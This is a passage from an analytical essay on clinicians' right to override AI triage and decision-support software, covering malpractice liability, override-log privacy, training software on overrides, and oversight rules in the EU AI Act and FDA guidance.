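Section 303 of the U.S. Senate bill states that nothing in the bill would protect a clinician from a malpractice or negligence claim over care provided through an override. If the woman died after the nurse lowered her from level 2 to level 4, the hospital couldn't dismiss the nurse for the override, but the woman's family could sue. The bill's limit on sharing override data also has an exception for malpractice cases.

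When a nurse's negligent decision harms a patient, the hospital would usually pay the damages, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. The hospital could therefore owe damages for an override it wasn't allowed to punish. Hospitals can fairly object to this, which is another reason to let them discipline overrides that fall below the standard of care. The nurse may still have to testify, and any payment made in the nurse's name is recorded in a national database that hospitals can check before hiring.

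Lawmakers could instead make clinicians immune from lawsuits over overrides. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of another California bill, explains that legislatures tend to avoid immunity because it makes injured people bear losses that others caused and reduces the incentive to take care. In triage, it would also give a nurse who ignored a correct warning more legal protection than a nurse who followed a wrong one.

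Licensing boards can also discipline a clinician without a lawsuit. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American boards that license doctors, issued guidance under which physicians remain responsible for their use of AI and for any resulting harm. Under the guidance, physicians should be able to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation. The American Nurses Association's 2015 code of ethics held nurses accountable for their practice even when a system or technology fails.

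These statements give clinicians a good reason to check the software's output. They help less when checking is impossible. For example, a nurse with three minutes per patient can't find out whether a program was trained on poor data. Holding the clinician responsible for every result also lets the boards, which don't license software companies, avoid saying what those companies should be responsible for.

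### The moral crumple zone and the liability sink

Some critics worry that an override right will make clinicians take the blame for bad software. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the general problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

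Lawton and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, arguing that a clinician who makes the final decision may be held legally liable for a recommendation they could do little to influence or check. Many doctors already expect this. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a colleague who trusted a program and lost a patient to suicide, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know."

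Devitt (2022) makes this argument about military operators who use AI to help choose targets. Armies often blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples". Devitt adds the term "cooked apples" for conscientious people whose working conditions leave them little chance of acting well, and who then take the blame or blame themselves. Software that selects and summarises the evidence may push an operator towards agreement while leaving a record that a human approved the strike.

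Devitt's main example is civilian. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The software kept changing its classification of her, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the year before, although research since the 1940s had shown that people watching a mostly reliable system lose concentration. The driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. (Devitt writes that a judge found the driver solely liable, which overstates what the courts decided.)

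The driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, so some blame was fair. Uber could also have prevented it by keeping the second person in the car or making the software more cautious. Uber was probably better placed to do so, because it knew about the problem in advance and could fix it for every car.

In Devitt's account, a person deserves moral blame only if they understand the situation, can intervene, and are free to choose. These conditions help distinguish an override right that only shifts blame to the nurse from one that also gives the nurse control. The nurse who sees the grey skin understands the situation. If the menu offers level 2, and the hospital allows the change without punishing it, the nurse can also intervene and choose freely. It would then be reasonable to blame the nurse for leaving the woman at level 4, partly because the nurse had the right to override.

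Suppose instead that the hospital announces an override right but assigns one nurse to 20 patients an hour, hides the override menu and counts overrides in performance reviews. The nurse has little control, but the hospital's lawyer can tell a jury that the nurse was free to change the level. The announcement has weakened the nurse's legal position and done little for patients. Under the old rule, the nurse could at least have argued that the hospital required obedience, as the advice-line nurse did with partial success.

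It is fairer to hold a triage nurse responsible than a soldier, provided the nurse has time to question the patient and challenge the automated decision. A nurse can usually see and question the patient, while a distant operator can't do the same with the people in a targeted building. Nursing has also long expected its members to challenge orders.

Product law can also move responsibility towards the clinician. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, an American drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine works differently when AI supports a clinician than when it advises patients directly. When AI supports a clinician, the software company could say that it told the hospital about the program's limits and that the clinician should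 have allowed for them. A specific warning, such as "this tool does not assess appearance", would be more useful to a triage nurse than a general instruction to use clinical judgment, which would mostly help the company defend itself in court.

### What AB 2575 would have changed

AB 2575, the vetoed California bill, contained a partial remedy. If the woman's family sued the developer over the wrong level 4, the developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. If the court agreed, the developer would pay nothing.

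The enrolled text, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces, would have barred anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" the clinical software from making that argument. It would still have allowed other defences, including evidence of comparative fault (each party's share of the blame), so a jury could have found the nurse mostly responsible.

Suppose the family's losses are $600,000 in lost income and other financial costs and $400,000 for the loss of her companionship. In California, any defendant at fault can generally be required to pay all of the financial losses, but only its own share of the rest. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the nurse, the developer could owe up to $840,000. If the developer's share were only 10%, it could still owe up to $640,000, though it could ask the hospital to repay part of that. If the nurse's failure were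 a superseding cause, the developer would owe nothing.

A hospital that employed the nurse would be liable for the nurse's negligence anyway, so the clause would have mattered more where an independent doctor failed to override software that the hospital had chosen.

Two additions to the final text favoured defendants. Developers and hospitals could present evidence that they had taken reasonable precautions, including clear disclaimers about the software's limits. The bar also didn't apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians who provide direct care, so a doctor who had chosen the software for a small practice could still have raised the defence.

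California already has a related law, AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that AI autonomously caused the harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument, but it cited Air Canada's attempt. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a discount, was a "separate legal entity." The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

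AB 316 stops the developer in the woman's case from arguing that its program acted on its own, but current law still lets it argue that the nurse should have caught the mistake. AB 2575 would have stopped the developer from using the nurse's failure to override as a complete defence.

Business groups objected that AB 316 might keep out relevant evidence about causation or other people's fault. The California Legislature responded by amending the bill to preserve such evidence, in much the same words that AB 2575 later used.

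The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) attributes hospitals' worry about being unable to correct bad overrides to the bill's "liability provisions," but that worry concerns the ban on retaliation. The superseding-cause clause instead covered cases in which a clinician fails to override a mistaken output.

A better objection to the clause is that it might have changed few verdicts. Courts don't usually treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and any developer can foresee that a busy nurse will sometimes accept a wrong recommendation. Another objection is that the clause could have raised prices, if developers expected to pay more often for clinicians' lapses. The clause's main benefit would probably have been in settlement talks, where a developer could no longer threaten to escape liability altogether.

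### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, so older triage programs will mostly stay under the 1985 rules.

A patient who sues under the directive must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

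Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the patient is not reduced when another person's act or omission, such as a clinician's failure to override, contributes to the injury along with a defect. In the example above, a European manufacturer of defective software could owe the family the full amount of any damages the directive covers, even if the nurse was 90% at fault. The manufacturer could then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

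The manufacturer's best argument would come earlier, when the court decides whether the software was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. The manufacturer could argue that a triage program without information about skin colour is safe enough because a nurse sees every patient and can change the level. The family could reply that nurses foreseeably trust the program, especially when busy. An override right would therefore still matter in Europe to the argument about how safe the software had to be.

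The directive contains little about clinicians or hospitals that only use a product. A hospital that substantially modifies software outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. Otherwise, national law still governs claims for careless treatment. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

### Dividing the duties

A sensible division would give each party responsibility for the failures it can best prevent. The table describes three versions of the woman's death at level 4.

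| | Main duties | When it should bear most of the liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the software on suitable patients, disclose its error rates and blind spots, and repair known faults | A coding fault made the program ignore her fast pulse, and she looked well |
| Hospital | Test the software locally, provide enough staff and a working override, and leave reasonable overrides unpunished | The nurse tried to raise her level, but she stayed at level 4 while the charge nurse was busy |
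| Clinician | Assess the patient, act on what they notice, and record the reason | The nurse saw that she was grey and sweating, had the time and authority to act, and left the level unchanged |

Real cases will often combine these failures. If the program failed to account for the pulse and the nurse ignored the grey skin, both the developer and the nurse contributed, and a jury would have to divide the fault. It should consider how much time the nurse had, what the developer had disclosed, and whether nurses at that hospital could override the program without trouble. It should give very little weight to a right to override that exists only in a policy document.

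Working out each party's share of the responsibility requires experts and access to the software, and the family could wait years for an answer. It would be simpler for the hospital to compensate the family first and then recover the developer's share, since the hospital is already liable for its nurses and has the contract with the developer.

A contract between a hospital and a vendor may undo the law's division of responsibility. Medical Economics notes that such agreements can shift liability long before a case reaches court. A hospital might promise to reimburse the developer for any damages, perhaps because it is small and has little power to negotiate. The enrolled version of AB 2575 didn't address such promises, so a developer could have lost its defence against the patient and still recovered the damages from the hospital. A law that divides these duties should therefore stop developers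 from using contracts to pass on the cost of their own faults.

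## What override records are used for, and who may see them

A jury dividing the fault for the woman's death at level 4 would need to know what the program recommended, what the nurse saw and when the nurse acted. The hospital needs the same facts to find out whether its software is failing. But override data, the records of when staff followed or departed from the software's output, also show how each nurse works, so nurses have reason to care who reads them.

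### What a useful record holds

The table shows a useful record for the version of the case where the nurse moves the woman from level 4 to level 2.

| Part of the record | Example | What it helps reviewers find |
|---|---|---|
| Output and software version | Level 4, version 3.2 | Errors that began with an update |
| What the nurse saw | The level and a short explanation, before the nurse had entered anything | Signs that the screen influenced the nurse |
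| Decision taken | Level 2 | The size and direction of the disagreement |
| Reason | "Grey and sweating" | Information that the program lacks |
| Time | Output at 2:14 a.m., change at 2:15 a.m. | Delays, such as a wait for approval |
| Outcome | Heart attack confirmed at 3:05 a.m. | Patients who came to harm |

The hospital needs the same record when a nurse accepts the recommendation. Otherwise it can't calculate how often nurses override.

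American certification rules require less. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), a guide from the federal office that certifies health record software, lists the minimum: the alert or other intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. The list omits the software version and the patient's outcome, and it applies only to what the office calls evidence-based interventions, a separate category from predictive models.

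ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) says the software must let "a limited set of identified users" export these records. In practice, those users can be managers. Ontada's *New Decision Support Interventions Feedback Report*, a help page for a medical records program, says administrators can see who submitted feedback, when, and what they wrote. In another program, Sevocity's *CDSI Report* lists a selected user's actions and reasons, and the person running the report can save it to their own computer.

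On December 28, 2026, a new federal rule ends the requirement that developers of certified software disclose how they trained and tested their predictive tools, so hospitals will depend more on their own records. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) advises hospitals to record which alerts staff overrode, which outputs they reversed and how long each review took.

### Finding faults in the software

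*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how override counts were used to look for faulty alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. In the first half of 2023, about 1,500 different alerts interrupted staff, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and they overrode it 98% of the time. An expert panel found that the alert was responding to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's general problem list, rather than to the reason for admission. A manager who didn't know this and saw that a nurse had dismissed 98% of her suicide alerts might have thought she was a danger to patients.

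Overrides of another alert, which warned that a patient was in the wrong kind of isolation for an infection, rose suddenly. Counts couldn't explain the rise, and technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews with its users pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking against COVID-19.

Override comments can reveal faults that don't show up in counts. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and Ray, 2019) reports that comments exposed malfunctions in 26% of the active rules in one system. Strongly negative comments predicted whether a rule was broken, but the number of comments didn't. The paper suggests that a hospital with few resources could simply search for irritable words. Nurses may therefore be least willing to let managers read the comments that are most useful for finding faults.

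Override records can also inform the public without naming anyone. Medicare is testing AI in prior authorization in six states. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software hadn't. Some of these approvals may not have been overrides, if the software was only referring uncertain requests to a person.

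### Why staff may hide disagreements

Suppose the log shows that a triage nurse saw equal numbers of Black and white patients last month, and raised the triage level of 30 Black patients and 10 white ones. The program may underestimate how sick Black patients are, as Optum's did. The nurse may also be biased or careless. If most of the nurse's colleagues show the same pattern, the program is more likely the cause. Checking this requires comparing individual nurses, which a hospital couldn't do if it deleted every name without replacing it with a code number.

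A nurse who expects managers to judge her by the override log can stop overriding or choose a reason that nobody will question. In two Saudi hospitals, staff gave the reason "physician approved override" for 43.3% of the medication alerts they overrode and selected no reason for another 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Fewer than 0.5% of overrides had a typed explanation, and 68% of those explanations were nonsense, such as "CCCC". The figures don't show whether staff were afraid or in a hurry, but either way the engineers learned very little about the alerts.

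Hiding override reasons from everyone would be no better. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that many reasons described the alert as inaccurate, which engineers need to know. In other cases, clinicians gave a reason that left the problem to another person, who often could not see it.

### What the Senate bill would restrict

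The U.S. Senate bill defines override data as any data "related to adherence to or deviation from" the software's output, including audit data and metadata such as the time of a click. Because the definition also covers accepted outputs, a hospital couldn't avoid the rule by renaming its override report an adherence score.

Each employer would need a policy that prohibits "sharing" override data on a specific professional, or on a group if someone could reasonably infer who its members are. One exception lets the employer tell patients or their representatives about a decision in the patient's care. The other covers civil, criminal and administrative actions involving malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. The woman's family could therefore use the log in a lawsuit, as could a nurse suing over retaliation. The bill also states that it doesn't stop an employer from reviewing how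 well the software performs.

The bill doesn't define "sharing". An analyst who emails a nurse's figures to a manager has plainly shared them, but if the manager opens the report directly, that may not count as sharing. If it doesn't, managers could still look up any nurse's figures.

A broad definition, on the other hand, would cover information that colleagues need. When the nurse moves the woman to level 2, the doctor needs to know who did it and why. That would be override data on a specific professional, and neither exception mentions colleagues. A regulator probably wouldn't punish a hospital for keeping a normal chart, but cautious hospital lawyers might still hide useful information. The bill also has no exception for data that a nurse agrees to share, for example with a union representative. The health department could address some of these problems through regulations.

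### Four night nurses

Removing names from override records doesn't always hide who made the overrides. Suppose four nurses share a ward's night shifts, and each handles 50 recommendations a month. In March they override 28 of 200 recommendations. In April one nurse is on leave, and the other three override 9 of 150. If those three also made 9 overrides in March, the absent nurse made the other 19. Anyone who knows the roster can then estimate that she overrides 38% of recommendations and her colleagues 6%. If only one nurse works each night, the date of an override is enough to identify who made it.

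The bill sets no minimum group size, but its test of reasonable inference would probably stop the hospital from sharing these monthly figures. The hospital could combine the ward's figures with those of seven other wards of the same size, but it would then find local faults more slowly. If a broken monitor raised one ward's override rate from 8% to 16%, the combined rate would rise only from 8% to 9%.

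Someone therefore needs to see the ward's own figures, preferably someone with no say over the nurses' schedules or evaluations. The bill may allow this as a review of the software's performance, but doesn't make clear whether the reviewer could receive data that identify the nurses.

### A clinician whose overrides harm patients

Suppose a nurse lowers the triage level of 60 patients in six months, and four of them come to serious harm. If the usual risk is 2%, the hospital would expect about one. This could be bad luck, since about three in 100 equally careful nurses would have four or more such cases by chance. The nurse may also work in an area with sicker patients. Still, the hospital should look into it quickly.

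Incident reports might alert the hospital to each injury, but it may need the log to connect them. Under the bill, the analyst who noticed the pattern might not be allowed to tell the chief nurse. The exception for legal actions may not apply until a patient sues or a licensing board opens a case, and by then a fifth patient could be hurt. The permission to review the software may not help either, because here the software may be fine. The bill needs another exception to let independent clinicians examine identifiable records when there is a specific concern about patient safety.

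### Confidential reporting in aviation and medicine

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not for an accident or a crime. The system works because NASA wants the information but has no power over the pilot's licence or job.

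An override log is more like the data that aircraft record automatically. Many airlines analyse data from routine flights to find patterns such as unstable landings, under agreements that restrict their use for discipline. The analysts usually don't see the crew's names. If they need to ask a crew what happened, a gatekeeper, often a member of the pilots' union, looks up the names and contacts them. A hospital could use a gatekeeper to ask the four night nurses about a rise in overrides without telling their manager who made them.

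Legal protection for peer review in medicine does more to keep information from a patient's lawyer than from a clinician's employer. State laws commonly keep a peer review committee's discussions out of malpractice trials so that doctors and nurses will speak frankly about mistakes. But the hospital runs the committee and can often act on its findings.

Hospitals can also send reports to outside Patient Safety Organizations, which study errors from many hospitals. A 2005 federal law keeps these reports confidential and forbids employers to punish staff for making them in good faith. The law protects a nurse's report that the triage program missed a heart attack, but not the nurse's decision to override the program. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the Joint Commission (the main American hospital accreditor) and CHAI (an industry coalition), recommends this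 kind of confidential reporting for unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and software that gets much worse after an update.

Such reports are voluntary, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a program fails. A hospital would need both the reports and its own log. The table shows one way to divide access to the log.

| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| Staff treating the patient | The override, the reason and the nurse's name, in the patient's chart |
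| The nurse | All of their own records |
| Independent reviewers | Individual cases, with a code number for each nurse |
| The gatekeeper | The names behind the code numbers |
| Line managers | Figures for groups large enough to hide individuals |
| The developer | Outputs, versions, reasons and outcomes, without names |
| Patients and courts | The patient's own record, and other data that a legal case requires |

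To deal with careless staff, the hospital could set a rule in advance for when the gatekeeper must release a name, such as when two reviewers independently find that a nurse's decisions repeatedly fell below the standard of care.

### Why raw logs mislead

Even someone with full access to the log couldn't tell whether an override helped, because the override changes what happens next. If the program rates 1,100 patients level 4 and nurses move 100 of them to level 2, the log has no record of how those 100 would have fared at level 4.

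| | Patients | Deaths recorded | Deaths if all had stayed at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse left the patient at level 4 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Nurse moved the patient to level 2 | 100 | 3 | 9 |

In the log, 3% of the patients whose level the nurses changed died, against 0.2% of the others, because the nurses picked out the sickest patients. Their overrides saved six lives, but nobody can observe the figures in the last column, so a careless analyst might conclude that overrides are dangerous.

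An analyst could make the opposite mistake and count an override as necessary only if the patient died. That rule would count 97 of the 100 overrides as false alarms, including the six that saved a life. If developers retrained the program on those labels, it would learn to assign similar patients to level 4. The pneumonia model that recommended sending asthmatics home made a similar error because good care had kept their death rate low.

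The log can also make a nurse's judgment look better than it is. If a nurse moves only healthy patients to level 2, nearly all of them will survive, but the overrides will have done nothing but fill beds.

### Blinded review of a random sample

One remedy is to have experienced clinicians judge the decision instead of the outcome. Each month, the hospital could draw 100 overrides and 100 accepted recommendations at random. Two reviewers would independently assign each patient a triage level from the facts available at the time, without seeing the program's level, the nurse's level or what happened later. The outcome should be hidden because people tend to judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly.

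A sample of this size gives only a rough answer. If the reviewers agreed with the nurse in 60 of the 100 overrides, the true share could easily be from 50% to 70%. The sample is even less reliable for finding rare mistakes. If 1% of accepted recommendations were wrong, a review of 100 cases would have a 37% chance of finding none of the mistakes, and a 95% chance of finding at least one would require about 300 cases. The hospital should therefore also review every patient who went to intensive care soon after getting a low triage level, and report those cases separately from the random sample.

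Reviewers also can't see the patient. They can take "grey and sweating" into account if the nurse wrote it down, but if the nurse only chose "clinical judgment" from a menu, reviewers will read about a woman with indigestion and nearly normal vital signs, and will probably choose level 4.

### Training software on overrides

Developers may want to use override records to improve the software automatically. In April 2026, Singh, Gupta and colleagues at a company called Altitude proposed a way to do this for software that helps manage chronic diseases, in *Learning from Disagreement*. The idea grew out of Altitude's work with clinicians who used such software.

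The method comes from chatbot training, in which people choose between two answers and developers adjust the model to favour the kind people choose. A doctor who rejects a recommended drug and refers the patient to a specialist has likewise chosen one option over another. The proposed record contains the patient's condition, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, what the clinician did, the clinician's identity, how the clinic is paid, and the patient's later outcome. Payment matters because a clinic that charges for each visit may gain from an unnecessary referral.

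Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types, each of which calls for a different response.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the developers change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something the software doesn't | The information the software receives |
| Judgment | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | How the software ranks the options |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff | Nothing |
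| Protocol | A local rule requires something else | The software's description of local rules |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and the help on offer |

The nurse who notices the grey skin makes a context override. The right response is to add a field for the patient's appearance rather than rate every woman of 58 with indigestion as urgent. Clinicians wouldn't label their own overrides, so another model would have to guess the type of each override from the action they took instead, their past overrides, their colleagues' choices and any reason they gave.

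The proposal accounts for differences in skill by giving each clinician a score, κ, between 0 and 1 for each area of care. The weight of a clinician's choices is then β = β₀ + β₁κ, where the developers choose the constants β₀ and β₁. The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which software drops good advice because many clinicians don't feel able to follow it.

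Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it, while 15 experienced ones accept it. If every choice counts equally, the software will learn to stop recommending the drug. Suppose instead that choices are weighted by skill, with scores of 0.2 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. With both constants set to 1, β is 1.2 for the first group and 1.9 for the second. The formulas use β twice, so each choice affects the ranking in proportion to β². The totals are about 50 against the drug (35 × 1.44) and 54 in favour (15 × 3.61), so the software keeps recommending it. If β₁, the constant that multiplies the skill score, is 0.5 instead, the totals are about 42 and 32, and the software drops the drug. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on constants that Singh and colleagues don't estimate.

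The system estimates a clinician's skill from how well its current model predicts the clinician's choices. A nurse who often notices things the software can't detect would be hard to predict, and might get a low score and less influence. Singh and colleagues recognise that this is circular. They would check the trained model against patients' outcomes, using statistical methods that compare similar patients, but those methods can't adjust for signs that nobody recorded, such as grey skin.

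They also warn that the software could stop making a correct recommendation and the override rate wouldn't reveal the error. Clinicians can't override advice they don't see, so the rate would look excellent.

The proposal includes a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have skill gaps and in which areas. This could help managers arrange training, but it would also show them an assessment of named staff based on their overrides, which the Senate bill appears to prohibit. Clinicians who knew about the dashboard might choose more carefully what to record.

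Singh and colleagues say validation is under way but report no test results. They also haven't established that the system would settle on stable answers when all its models are trained together. Their estimate that 50 clinicians could generate 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months is illustrative. They consider a safeguard against learning clinicians' biases about particular groups of patients necessary before large-scale use, but the design doesn't have one yet.

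### Overrides made out of fear or fatigue

None of the five types covers fear, and when a frightened nurse accepts a bad recommendation, there is no override to classify. Suppose the triage program wrongly assigns level 4 to 100 similar patients, and nurses notice 60 of the mistakes. If the nurses feel free to act, the log shows 60 overrides and 40 acceptances, and training the program on these choices, weighted equally, would move such patients to a more urgent level. If fear prevents three-quarters of those overrides, the log shows 15 overrides and 85 acceptances, and training would reinforce the program's mistake. Collecting more records wouldn't help, because the same fear would distort them.

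Fatigue distorts the records in the other direction. Suppose a sepsis alert fires for 100 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, and tired nurses dismiss 95 of the alerts, including 16 of the correct ones. Software trained on those dismissals would learn not to alert for patients with sepsis. Singh and colleagues would ignore overrides made for lack of time, but a habitual dismissal takes one click and may look the same in the records as a considered one.

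Developers could avoid much of this by training on the blinded reviewers' judgments instead of the raw log, though they would have far fewer examples. Having nurses enter their own triage level before seeing the program's would guard against automation bias and also show how much disagreement the log doesn't record. If the two levels differed in 100 cases and nurses overrode the program in only 20, the gatekeeper could ask some of the nurses about the other 80. Some will have had good reasons to change their minds, and others may admit that they didn't want an argument.

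## Certifying a system whose users may reject its output

A developer that retrains a triage program still has to show that the new version is safe. The easiest test, running it on past patients' records and counting how often it is right, measures only the program's accuracy. That alone doesn't show how good the final triage decisions will be, because they also depend on a nurse who may reject the program's output.

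### What the program and the nurse detect together

A program's sensitivity, *S*, is the share of urgent patients it correctly marks as urgent. Let *d* be the share of those correct alarms that nurses dismiss, and *c* the share of the program's misses that nurses catch. Together, the program and the nurses detect this share of urgent patients:

*S*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *S*)*c*

The table applies the formula, with invented figures, to one program in three settings.

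| | *S* | *d* | *c* | Urgent patients detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Hospital B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 91.5% |
| Either hospital, if nurses are afraid to override | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 88.7% |

A regulator that looked only at the program's 90% would think patients at hospital A were much safer than they are. For every 100 urgent patients, A's nurses dismiss 18 correct alarms and catch only three cases the program missed. At hospital B, nurses dismiss 4.5 correct alarms and catch six missed cases, so the 90% slightly understates how many urgent patients are identified.

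The regulator could also reject the better product if it required a sensitivity of 85%. Suppose a rival program has a sensitivity of 80% but explains its ratings so clearly that nurses everywhere use it as well as hospital B's nurses use theirs. With *d* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.60, nurses and the rival program together would detect 88% of urgent patients, far more than hospital A detects now.

Nurses improve on the program's sensitivity, *S*, only if *c*/*d* is greater than *S*/(1 − *S*), where *c* is the share of the program's misses that they catch and *d* is the share of its correct alarms that they dismiss. For a program with 90% sensitivity, *c* must be more than nine times *d*. At 99%, it must be more than 99 times *d*, so even nurses who caught 60% of the program's misses would lower sensitivity if they dismissed more than about 0.6% of its correct alarms.

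Sensitivity doesn't count false alarms, which nurses may be good at removing. Suppose hospital A sees 1,000 patients, 100 of them urgent, and the program wrongly marks 180 of the other 900 as urgent. The nurses dismiss 108 of these false alarms but wrongly mark 36 other non-urgent patients as urgent, which leaves 108 false alarms. Compared with the program alone, the nurses miss 15 more urgent patients but wrongly rank 72 fewer patients as urgent. Their overrides do more harm than good if missing an urgent patient is more than 4.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

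The last row of the table is awkward for supporters of override rights because fear of punishment raises detection at hospital A, where nurses override badly, even though it lowers detection at hospital B. But hospital A would do better to find out why its nurses dismiss so many correct alarms, since punishing overrides would also discourage the nurse who notices that a woman with indigestion is grey from overriding the system.

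If nobody reviews the output, *d* and *c* are both zero and the system's sensitivity equals the program's. This is roughly true of some of the tuberculosis screening that Brown and Yamoah describe. An early study in Tanzania measured how well the X-ray software distinguished people with tuberculosis from people without it, and recommended more research on where to use the software in the diagnostic process. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may have no way to ask for a human reader.

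### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union product law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and decide in any particular situation to "disregard, override or reverse the output". The maker can build the necessary measures into the software or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

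None of this applies to medical software yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the rules on high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2028, as the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The date for the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act is December 2, 2027.

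Triage software could fall under either date, because Annex III lists emergency patient triage and a triage program can also be a medical device. The European Commission tries to resolve this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains that a triage program follows the route for regulated products, which has the later date, if it is a medical device and needs an independent assessor's approval. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that the draft also treats software that prioritises emergency department patients as high-risk, even if it makes no formal clinical assessment. Such a program would presumably have to comply by December 2027.

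A hospital that writes its own program may avoid the device route. Guidance from MDCG (2025), a group of EU medical device authorities, lists in-house devices among those that don't meet that route's conditions, because no outside assessor examines them. Annex III might still cover an in-house triage program, but probably not an in-house sepsis score for patients already on a ward.

The rules may change again before 2028. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer whom Eglovitch interviewed, said the Omnibus lets the Commission waive AI Act requirements that device law already imposes. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main law governing medical AI, so a duty to allow overrides might eventually apply to hospitals through that law instead.

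Article 14 doesn't forbid employers from punishing staff who override a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closest to protecting them, by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. A nurse moved to night shifts after an override could argue that the hospital had given her the authority in name only. But the article creates no complaint procedure or remedy for her, and leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and resources.

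The AI Act also extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the Act. Once the duties apply, a nurse could use those rules if she reported that the hospital gave its staff no real authority to override. The rules would not protect her for the override itself, because it is not a report, and nurses in California face the same gap.

A maker could help close the gap by stating in the instructions for a high-risk system that hospitals must not penalise reasonable overrides. The AI Act requires hospitals to follow those instructions, so a hospital that ignored this condition might be breaking the Act as well as its promise to staff. But few makers would tell customers how to manage their nurses unless regulators gave them a reason to.

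### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the possibility of an override can exempt clinical software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces the exemption to a law that Congress passed in 2016. To qualify, software for clinicians must not analyse medical images or signals, must use ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision without dictating it. The maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

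FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. It recommends that makers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and how well it worked in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag any missing patient data for the clinician.

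The FDA doesn't accept independent review by clinicians as a safeguard for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because they are unlikely to have time for it. It doesn't intend to regulate a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from a few ordinary facts, such as blood pressure and smoking history, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. It would also regulate software that raises an alarm when it finds signs of sepsis or stroke in a patient's information, though many drug-interaction warnings can qualify for an exemption.

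The guidance doesn't define "time-sensitive" in minutes or hours. A program that tells a nurse how long a woman with a possible heart attack can wait would presumably be regulated. Regulating it is sensible, since the nurse has only a few minutes for the whole assessment.

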